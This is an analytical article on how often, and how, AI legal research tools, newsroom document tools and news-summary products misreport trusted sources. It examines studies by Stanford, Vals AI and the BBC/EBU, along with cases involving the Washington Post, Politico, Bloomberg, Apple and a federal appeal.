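The published figure for each cause is a share of a tool's hallucinations. Multiplying it by that tool's hallucination rate gives the approximate share of all questions on which the fault contributed to a hallucination.

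| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Source did not apply | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| Reasoning error, including misreading | 5% | 20% | 8% |

The three tools had similar problems finding the right source. Nearly all of Westlaw's excess hallucinations came from reasoning errors, which contributed to a hallucination on one question in five, compared with one in twenty for Lexis+ AI. Agreeing with a user's mistaken premise was a rare cause of hallucinations. Westlaw and Lexis+ AI both drew on large professional collections, so document quality probably doesn't explain the gap between them. Longer answers, a different model or different instructions could all have contributed.

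These figures offer some support for the view that generation fails even with good sources, but the categories depend on the graders' inferences. If the system had cut the crucial sentence before passing a case to the model, the error would look like misreading to a grader who saw only the full case.

### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study covered only its Practical Law tool. The company granted access after those results came out. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI on Trial* (2024), added the Westlaw results on 30 May 2024, a week after the summary first appeared.

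Both vendors disputed the findings. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters said its internal testing had found a lower hallucination rate and offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks. The lower rate may well be accurate, because customers probably ask easier questions than the researchers did.

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they made the questions difficult on purpose and did not intend to estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in everyday work. They wanted to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the vendors' marketing suggested. Only the vendors know what their customers ask, and none had published evidence for its claims. A few dozen clear failures refute the claim that a tool is "hallucination-free", however unusual the questions, but neither those failures nor an internal test that nobody else can inspect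 can establish an everyday rate.

The 2024 rates do not describe today's tools. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the test, then a new assistant called Protégé in January 2025. Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025. The general models available to such products have also improved greatly since GPT-4. The study remains useful mainly for its account of how these systems fail, though the mix of failures may also have changed. Correcting the published examples would not show that a vendor has solved the problem, which is one reason the researchers kept half of their questions private.

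### Legal tools against web search

A later evaluation, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, comes closer to testing the value of a professional collection. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of everyday practice. In July 2025 Vals AI put them to three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT, which searched the web. Lawyers working without generative AI also answered them. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing where it came from.

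ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, and the legal tools scored between 78% and 81%. The legal tools averaged six points higher on authoritativeness, which measures whether an answer cited valid and relevant sources. On this evidence, a professional collection improved citations more than it improved accuracy. The lawyers scored 69% overall, lower than every AI product.

Evaluators gave each answer up to three points, with two for a correct conclusion that had minor mistakes or omissions. An accuracy score of 80% therefore does not mean that one answer in five contained an error, as the first LLRX article infers. If 40% of answers earned three points and the rest earned two, the score would be 80% even though most answers were imperfect. The score would also be 80% if 80% of answers earned three points and the rest earned none. Because the score combines omissions with false statements, it cannot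 be used to calculate a rate of unsupported claims.

The results also show a drawback of a closed collection. ChatGPT beat the legal tools on authoritativeness only on questions that needed the latest information. One such question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. ChatGPT found two of the three states in the reference answer, though it cited an article instead of the laws. Each legal tool missed at least one state, and some found none. None of them mentioned that Colorado had just repealed its law.

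When ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment or law, it sometimes said so and then answered from its training data. Evaluators often gave these answers partial credit, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Vals AI also told every system which body of law to search, for example with the instruction "Search California primary law". This made it easier for the systems to choose a source that applies, which was one of the main problems in the Stanford study. Even so, scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction.

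Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders do not appear in the results. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results. Vendors have more reason to withdraw after a poor score, so the published scores may overstate how well legal tools perform as a group. They also do not show how the current products of LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters perform.

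### When people edit the output

Lawyers normally revise what a tool gives them. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that assessed the finished work. The researchers asked 127 law students to complete six legal tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with the reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves from legal sources, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine.

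Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reported that graders found three hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI, 11 with o1-preview and four without any AI. If every student finished every task, each condition produced 254 pieces of work, so hallucinations were rare in all three. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucinations, a split at least as uneven as three and 11 would still occur about 6% of the time. The difference between three with Vincent AI and four without AI is too small to be meaningful.

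The trial suggests that people can use a legal tool with retrieval without inventing more than people working unaided. But the students could have corrected the tool's mistakes before handing in their work, so the count does not measure how much Vincent AI itself invented. As in the Stanford study, the comparison model was given no documents, so the effect of vetting remains unknown.

The work contained few invented facts but was not more accurate overall. Law360 reported that Vincent AI barely changed accuracy on most tasks and lowered it on one. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), an account of the 2025 working paper, notes that o1-preview improved the depth of legal analysis in three tasks. The two tools helped in different ways. The trial used products from 2024, and legal products now increasingly combine retrieval with reasoning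 models.

### Invented quotations in a federal appeal

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a criminal appeal in the Sixth Circuit, the defendant's lawyer did not properly check the output of CoCounsel, the Thomson Reuters assistant whose original developer had promised that it "does not make up facts". The judges became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". The lawyer admitted that a staff member had uploaded lower-court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which the lawyer then worked on for six hours.

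The judges identified three invented quotations in the briefs, one attributed to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and the others to two earlier decisions of the same court. All three sources exist, but none contains the quotation attributed to it, and the judges could not find similar wording in any relevant authority. The briefs also misdescribed both decisions. They said that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a longer sentence for a defendant's leading role in a crime, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had set aside such an increase, but over how to count participants, which did not matter to this appeal. The briefs said there was no evidence that the defendant in *Anthony* had supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded the point.

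The lawyer accepted that AI had produced the quotations and took responsibility for failing to check them. The court refused to pay for the lawyer's work on the appeal, appointed a replacement and referred the matter for possible discipline. Its opinion cites the Stanford study as a reason for caution even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

Every disputed citation in *Farris* would pass a check that only confirms that the link leads to a real document. The case therefore shows that a product built around a vetted legal collection can contribute to fabrication as well as subtle misreading. The case cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because courts notice only some errors and nobody reports the accurate briefs. The opinion also does not establish whether CoCounsel retrieved the two decisions and misreported their text or wrote about them from memory.

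### Journalists' document collections

Reporters often work from a set of documents they gathered themselves, which is also a kind of vetted collection. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) assembled 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers.

They asked five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for details from particular court cases. They repeated the questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents. NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them, and ChatGPT both retrieved passages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro processed all the documents at once. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave only ten answers, five for each of the two smaller sets.

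Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM and 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini. The paper's methods section lists ten answers from ChatGPT and 15 from Gemini, while its results section reverses these counts. Both rates are 40% either way, but other figures suggest that the methods section is right. The paper reports an average of four hallucinations per faulty answer for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. Under the methods section's counts, Gemini gave six faulty answers and ChatGPT four, which brings the total across all three tools to 36 hallucinations. This fits the paper's statement that the five most serious hallucinations made up 14% of the total. The reversed counts would give 31 hallucinations, of which five would be 16%.

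The difference between the tools could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.15, comparing NotebookLM with the other two combined). One author did all the annotation, and nobody else checked it. Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to its use of citations, but acknowledge that the tools differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. They present the results as a guide to the kinds of error to expect, and the study is more useful for that than for its percentages.

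In most of the errors, the tools overinterpreted a document or dropped an attribution. They described an article as "written for a general audience" or a filing as "intended for legal practitioners" with no support in the documents. A senator's opinion at a hearing about the dangers of TikTok was presented as fact. In one of the most serious cases, ChatGPT described a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited. The tools also invented several quotations, although the paper's general conclusion is that they rarely made up facts.

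Narrowing the collection did not reliably help. ChatGPT and Gemini both hallucinated on the most specific question, whether they had ten documents or many more. That question named two documents, and both were always included. For a reporter, losing an attribution can be as damaging as getting a date wrong, because readers need to know who made an accusation before they can judge it.

### A system that records each step

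Users of commercial tools cannot see most of what happens between the question and the answer. Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, built a system that saved the output of every stage. It summarised the collection, planned several lines of search, wrote a report on each and merged the reports that passed a quality check. They ran it on a laptop with small models because newsrooms may not want to send confidential documents to an outside company.

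One collection held 64 articles and reports on the environmental impact of AI. The other held 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, including permits, building designs and legal filings. The researchers gave each report one point for every minor hallucination, two for every major one and three for every critical one, then averaged the totals.

| Model | AI and the environment: claims supported | Severity score | Trump golf course: claims supported | Severity score |
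|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 95% | 1.83 | 98% | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92% | 22.50 | 100% | 1.50 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 8.57 | Could not run | Could not run |

GPT-OSS did well on the golf course collection but badly on the one about AI and the environment, where it often referred to documents and facts that its searches had not returned. Hagar and colleagues suggest that it had learned a lot about AI and the environment in training and mixed this with what it retrieved. Its training probably covered little about Scottish planning permits, so it had less to add on the golf course. This explanation fits the earlier evidence that models use material from training, but the comparison cannot confirm it because the two collections also differ in size and type of document. Qwen showed no comparable difference between them. If the explanation is right, a newspaper that restricts a tool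 to its own archive could see more additions from training on heavily covered subjects than on local ones.

The problem is barely visible in the support rates. GPT-OSS had support for 92% of its claims but a severity score of 22.50, which requires at least 7.5 hallucinations per report even if every one was critical. If all of them were among the 8% of claims without support, each report must have contained at least 94 claims. Otherwise, the support rate did not capture some of the hallucinations. The second explanation seems likely, because Gemma had support for all its claims and still scored 8.57. All of GPT-OSS's formal citations also led to real passages in the collection, so a program that checked only the links would have found nothing wrong.

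Because the system kept its intermediate reports, the researchers could also see what changed when a model combined them. The process did not correct errors in the individual reports, so those errors passed into the final one. Qwen, the most reliable of the three models, added two severe hallucinations and an invalid citation while merging its reports on the golf course. It did no searching at that stage, so these errors came from the writing.

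## Errors and fabrication in AI news summaries

When reporters use tools like these, a journalist reads the output before it reaches the public. Several publishers also let a model write directly for readers, using their own articles as its source. These products are the closest news equivalent to a system restricted to vetted sources, because reporters and editors have already checked the source text. They also have a large audience. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that an average of 20% of survey respondents in nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary.

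Most of the evidence about these products comes from leaks, published corrections and a labour dispute. Like court cases, these can show that a model misreported good sources but not how often it did so, and few publishers disclose how many summaries they produce.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

The *Washington Post* launched "Your Personal Podcast" in its mobile app in December 2025. The app chooses *Post* stories to suit a listener's reading history, and synthetic hosts present them. In *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, Chappell (2025) reports how Bailey Kattleman, the *Post*'s head of product and design, described the process. One language model turns each story into a short script, a second checks the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice reads it out. Kattleman said everything was based on *Post* journalism. The design therefore combined trusted sources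 with an automated accuracy check.

Within two days, staff had found mistakes, which four people described to the news site Semafor. *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) lists mispronunciations, misattributed and invented quotations, and added commentary. Some podcasts presented the opinion of a person quoted in a story as the *Post*'s own position. Hagar and colleagues found a similar loss of attribution in journalists' document tools.

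Semafor did not publish any faulty script alongside its source article, so outsiders cannot trace how a particular error arose. There is little reason to doubt the errors happened, though, because the paper's head of standards, Karen Pensiero, told staff they had been "frustrating for all of us".

Three days later, Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reported that between 68% and 84% of scripts failed in three rounds of the company's internal tests. Testers passed or failed each script as a whole, and those from the newsroom judged whether it was publishable. The company wanted as full a list of problems as possible, so it told testers to fail any doubtful script "as a precaution". A script could presumably fail because of its tone or missing context, and the reported results do not separate those failures from invented quotations, so the figures are not a rate of fabrication.

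As with FACTS Grounding, judging whole texts gives a much higher failure rate than judging their parts. If each script had 20 sentences and faults occurred independently, failure rates of 68% and 84% would mean about 5.5% and 8.8% of sentences had a fault. Only some of those faults would be unsupported claims.

The internal review also concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The scripts already came from the paper's own articles, so a more reliable collection could not have helped much either. The remaining options included a different model, a stricter verifier or a human editor. Semafor does not report whether the testers saw scripts before or after the second model checked them. If they saw them afterwards, the check let through most of what they considered unpublishable.

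The product team recommended releasing the podcasts anyway, with a label warning that they could contain errors, and promised to keep working on the problems. A *Post* spokesperson told Semafor that the product was still in beta, an early public test. A note in the app advises listeners to verify information against the original articles, but that requires reading the stories the podcast was meant to replace.

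### Politico's reports and live summaries

MediaPost's *AI Fail* describes Report-Builder, a tool that let subscribers to Politico's professional service generate reports on niche policy subjects from the news outlet's archive. The reports were about 500 words long and cited articles by named journalists.

Tani (2025), in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, describes two kinds of error that staff found. In a report on abortion law in Indiana, the tool referred to the "potential overturning of Roe v. Wade", although the Supreme Court had overturned that ruling in 2022 and Politico itself had broken the news. Most likely, the search found an article from before the decision and the model repeated it. If so, the report was faithful to a source that was accurate when Politico published it. But Tani does not identify the retrieved articles, so the model could instead have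 relied on old training data.

A news archive contains outdated articles, just as a legal database contains overruled decisions, so the system has to recognise when a later story has replaced an earlier one. Politico's product team later corrected the error about *Roe*.

The other failure came from a trick question. A staff member asked what two nonexistent organisations, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about. The tool answered that the guild was worried about a data privacy proposal in a House committee, and that the plumbers supported a bill to reduce taxes on tips. It gave plausible reasons, such as the share of plumbers' income that comes from tips, and included a citation.

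The organisations came from the question, but the tool fabricated their lobbying and attached it to what look like details from real coverage of Congress. A reader who followed the citation might therefore find an accurate article about the privacy proposal and take it as confirmation. Few subscribers would ask about left-handed plumbers, but many might ask about a real trade association that Politico had never covered, and an invented answer would then be much harder to recognise.

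Politico's second product, Live Summaries, covered the 2024 Democratic convention and that year's vice-presidential debate. It is a weaker test of vetted sources because it summarised live events instead of finished articles. Techdirt's *Politico’s Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked ‘AI’ Continues To Go Terribly* quotes an account of two of its errors. During the convention, the tool misspelled the name of Kamala Harris's mother, and Politico took the post down without a correction. During the debate, it repeated JD Vance's term "illegal immigrants", which Politico does not let its writers use. The second post was an editorial failure because it broke house style, but it was not unfaithful, since Vance had used the term.

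The journalists' union, the PEN Guild, took Politico to arbitration, arguing that its contract required advance notice and human oversight of such tools. At a hearing in July 2025, management argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply to Report-Builder. Roush (2025) reports in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* that deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz testified that the tool was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. Asked whether he would publish some of the faulty reports as articles, Schatz said no, because their contents did "not reflect reality".

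That concession is stronger evidence of the errors than the union's complaints, because it came from a witness for the company. It also shows how little of the editorial process carried over to the summaries, since nobody checked the text that the model wrote from the articles editors had vetted.

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Report-Builder had produced "glaring errors" and misinterpretations, and that Politico had left factual errors in Live Summaries uncorrected. This account comes from the winning side and quotes only parts of the decision. Because the dispute concerned a labour contract, the arbitrator did not need to estimate how often the tools made errors.

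Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief said in a statement that they respected the decision (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). They did not dispute the errors, but stressed that the company had to adapt quickly to changes in how people find news. In May 2026, after months of negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*).

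### Bloomberg's bullet points

In January 2025, Bloomberg News began placing AI-written bullet points at the top of its articles. Its model had a simpler task, summarising one finished article at a time. As in the tests where researchers supply the right document, there was no search that could return the wrong one.

Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen AI summaries by the end of March, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One appeared above an article that correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but the summary gave the wrong time for a broader set of tariffs. The Washington Times (2025) describes another, above an article on the sale of steel mills, which wrongly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed the mill owner's plans. Bloomberg removed a third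 because it did not attribute a claim about when tariffs would begin.

Bloomberg replied that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards and that journalists had "full control" over whether a summary appeared, before and after publication. *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) reports that staff disputed the second claim, saying they could not stop the tool from publishing errors.

The corrections neither confirm nor refute the 99%. If Bloomberg published N summaries, a share r of them were faulty, and staff caught and corrected a share d of the faulty ones, then

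corrections = N × r × d.

Bloomberg did not publish how many summaries it produced or what share of the faulty ones its staff caught. Suppose, for illustration, that it produced 10,000 summaries in those months. The 36 corrections would then amount to 0.36% of summaries. If staff had caught every faulty summary, the fault rate would be 0.36%, but if they had caught only one in ten, it would be 3.6%. Bloomberg's own figure of 1% would be right if they had caught 36 of 100 faulty summaries.

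Bloomberg probably caught a larger share of errors than most operators would, because the reporter who wrote an article can quickly recognise a wrong summary of it. A tool that answers subscribers' private questions has no such reader. If Report-Builder gave a lobbyist a false answer, the lobbyist might be the only person to see it and might not know enough to recognise the error.

Bloomberg's 99% and the *Washington Post*'s pass rate of 16% to 32% describe similar tasks, and the gap is too large to attribute to the models alone. The *Post*'s testers looked for faults and failed doubtful cases. Bloomberg did not explain how it arrived at its figure, and it may have counted any summary that drew no complaints as meeting the standard. Both figures may be honest, but neither measures the share of summaries that misreport their source.

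### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's software worked from even shorter texts, condensing several alerts from the same app into a line or two on newer iPhones. In December 2024, the BBC complained that the software had shown a false claim under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. The same notification also correctly summarised stories about Syria and South Korea.

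A summary of *New York Times* alerts had contained a similar error the month before, reading "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, but nobody had arrested him. An alert is already close to the shortest accurate account of an event, and omitting the word "warrant" was enough to make the summary false.

In January 2025, another summary of a BBC alert stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when he had only reached the final. He won the final soon afterwards, so anyone who checked the claim a day later would have found it true, even though the alert did not support it.

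Apple first promised to show more clearly when its software had written a summary. Later that month, it suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps.

The publishers had written accurate alerts and had no part in summarising them. These cases are therefore clear examples of software misreporting good sources, but not of errors by a publisher's own product. They are also weak evidence about longer summaries, because the software ran small models and gave them very little context.

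### The broadcasters' audits

Two studies led by the BBC report error rates rather than isolated cases. They tested general assistants that searched the web, so they provide less direct evidence about vetted collections than the publishers' own products do.

In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered 100 questions about the news. They rated the answers in seven areas, including accuracy, attribution and the treatment of BBC content, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. They found a significant issue in 51% of answers. The BBC's report, published in February 2025, also found that 13% of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the cited article.

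The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC in a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which covered 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put 30 shared core questions to the free versions of the same four assistants, and could add its own. The broadcasters' journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers, and the main figures come from the 2,709 answers to core questions.

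The journalists found a significant issue in 45% of these answers. In a toolkit published with the study, the EBU defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

The sourcing figure covers several faults, including claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no links. An answer without links can still be faithful to its source text. Gemini accounts for much of the total, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. Without Gemini, the sourcing figure would be about 18%, and the share of answers with any significant issue would fall from 45% to about 34%.

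All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers, even though they differed widely in how well they cited their sources. Fixing Gemini's links would therefore make its answers easier to check but not necessarily more accurate.

### Bad sources and misreported ones

Each broadcaster began every question with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". The assistants could ignore this request, and often did. One Gemini response to an NPR journalist included a statement that it drew on NPR, but none of the 11 sources it listed were from NPR. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were from Wikipedia. The study's percentages therefore do not measure what happens when a system can retrieve only from a trusted publisher.

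The individual examples are more useful because the journalists compared many of them with the cited page. Some errors came from the source and others from the assistant.

| The assistant's claim | The cited source | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| A bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford (Copilot) | A BBC article from 2006 | Source out of date |
| Radio France had said that Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute (Gemini) | A satirical segment, by Gemini's own account | Source unsuitable |
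| Police reopened a murder inquiry after Peter Sullivan's exoneration (ChatGPT) | A BBC article: the inquiry began while the appeal was under way | Order of events changed |
| US tariffs applied to "fentanyl-related items" (Gemini) | A White House page: the tariffs punished inaction on fentanyl trafficking | Reason for the tariffs misread |
| Volodymyr Zelensky called a minerals deal "balanced and fair" (ChatGPT) | The same words, correctly attributed to a Ukrainian minister | Wrong speaker |
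| NATO membership gives the best security guarantees in modern history (Copilot) | An interview with a Czech politician | Opinion presented as fact |

A collection limited to BBC and Radio France output would still include the items behind the errors in the first two rows, which vetting is supposed to prevent. The bird flu article came from the BBC and the satire from Radio France. Someone would have to vet each item, or label it with its date and genre and make sure the system used the labels. Even a suitable label might not be enough, because Gemini's link for the Radio France segment went to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information in the answer.

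The other four sources were sound, but the assistants changed their meaning. The changes are small, and a reader might miss them without opening the source. Even so, the BBC's evaluator judged the one about the murder inquiry unfair to the police and expected it to lead to a complaint.

Some cases could belong to either group. When Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, asked who the Pope was in May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April. The model may have answered from training data or from an old page. Copilot made the same mistake in an answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, but the answer also gave the date of Francis's death. Copilot had evidently found up-to-date information, so a missing source cannot explain the error.

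When a trusted collection has nothing on a subject, an AI tool can misreport that absence as a denial by the source. In one case, the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found no coverage on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, and answered that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".

The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the first BBC study. Differences between questions also suggest that the sources were only part of the problem. When asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, the assistants gave answers with a significant issue other than sourcing 48% of the time, compared with 9% when asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The first question requires an assistant to follow a changing story, weigh several opinions and make some judgements, whereas it can copy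 the answer to the second from a single page.

### Altered quotations

Quotations are the easiest part of a news summary to check because their wording can be compared directly with the source. Of the 1,053 answers in the EBU study that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the accuracy of quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier BBC figure of 13%, which was a share of quotations rather than answers.

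Perplexity's answer about a strike by Birmingham refuse workers contained three faulty quotations. Two, attributed to the Unite union's side and to a council spokesperson, appear in none of the cited sources and seem to be invented. The third misquoted Sharon Graham, the union's general secretary. A BBC article had quoted her on "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation", which Perplexity rewrote as "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" and kept in quotation marks.

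The rewritten sentence would be nearly faithful as a paraphrase, though "compensation" is narrower than "mitigation". The quotation marks make it a false claim about Graham's exact words. A verifier that compares meanings could easily miss this error, because the source supports the gist. Searching the source for the quoted words would reveal it with very little computation, and an operator with a closed archive could do this for every quotation.

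Other changes affect the meaning. A ZDF article quoted the European Parliament saying that the criteria for joining the EU were "not up for negotiation". In Perplexity's version, the criteria "remain unmet", which changes a statement of principle into a judgment about Türkiye. Perplexity also left out the Parliament's name.

An assistant's false quotation can originate in news reports. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had actually called them "a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had paraphrased him as denouncing a "stupid" trade war. Radio-Canada's evaluator thought ChatGPT's mistake probably came from those reports. If so, ChatGPT extended the quotation marks from "stupid" to the outlets' whole phrase.

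### Signs of improvement

The BBC repeated its part of the test, which allows a rough comparison over six months. The table shows what share of the answers BBC journalists received had a significant issue.

| | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion confused with fact | 12% | 3% |

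A fall from 51% to 37% is very unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size. The assistants improved even though the first round used paid versions of three of them and the second used only free ones. The evidence that accuracy improved is weaker, because a fall from 31% to 25% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Much of the clear improvement was in context and in separating opinion from fact. The EBU warns that the questions and definitions also changed slightly between rounds.

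Both studies may be biased. The evaluators worked for the broadcasters whose journalism the assistants were using, and the EBU used the results to call for more control over its members' content and for action by regulators. Journalists also have good reason to be strict about claims made in their employer's name, since 42% of adults in separate BBC research said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. Strict judging might raise the number of "significant" issues, but it would not explain the altered quotations, which anyone can compare with the original.

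The percentages describe products from 2025, such as ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini running on 2.5 Flash. Developers have since released much stronger models. The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have followed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results in July 2026.

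More recent work suggests that factual accuracy may no longer be the main weakness. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get facts right but fail on context and judgement, in ways that support conspiracy theories. Such failures are harder to count than wrong dates, and a support rate may miss them.

### A quotation in the New York Times

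Press Gazette, a trade publication, keeps a list of AI mistakes in journalism. Many of the incidents described in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) involve fake authors or writers who broke their publisher's rules by using AI. These incidents are of little use for judging faithfulness, because there is no source text to compare the article with.

One 2026 case is closer to the errors in the broadcasters' audits. The *New York Times* published an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a direct quotation, though he had never said those words. Tobitt does not identify the text that the tool summarised, so it is unclear whether its sources were reliable or whether the summary was otherwise accurate. But even an accurate summary of a politician's views becomes a fabrication when someone prints it as the politician's own words.
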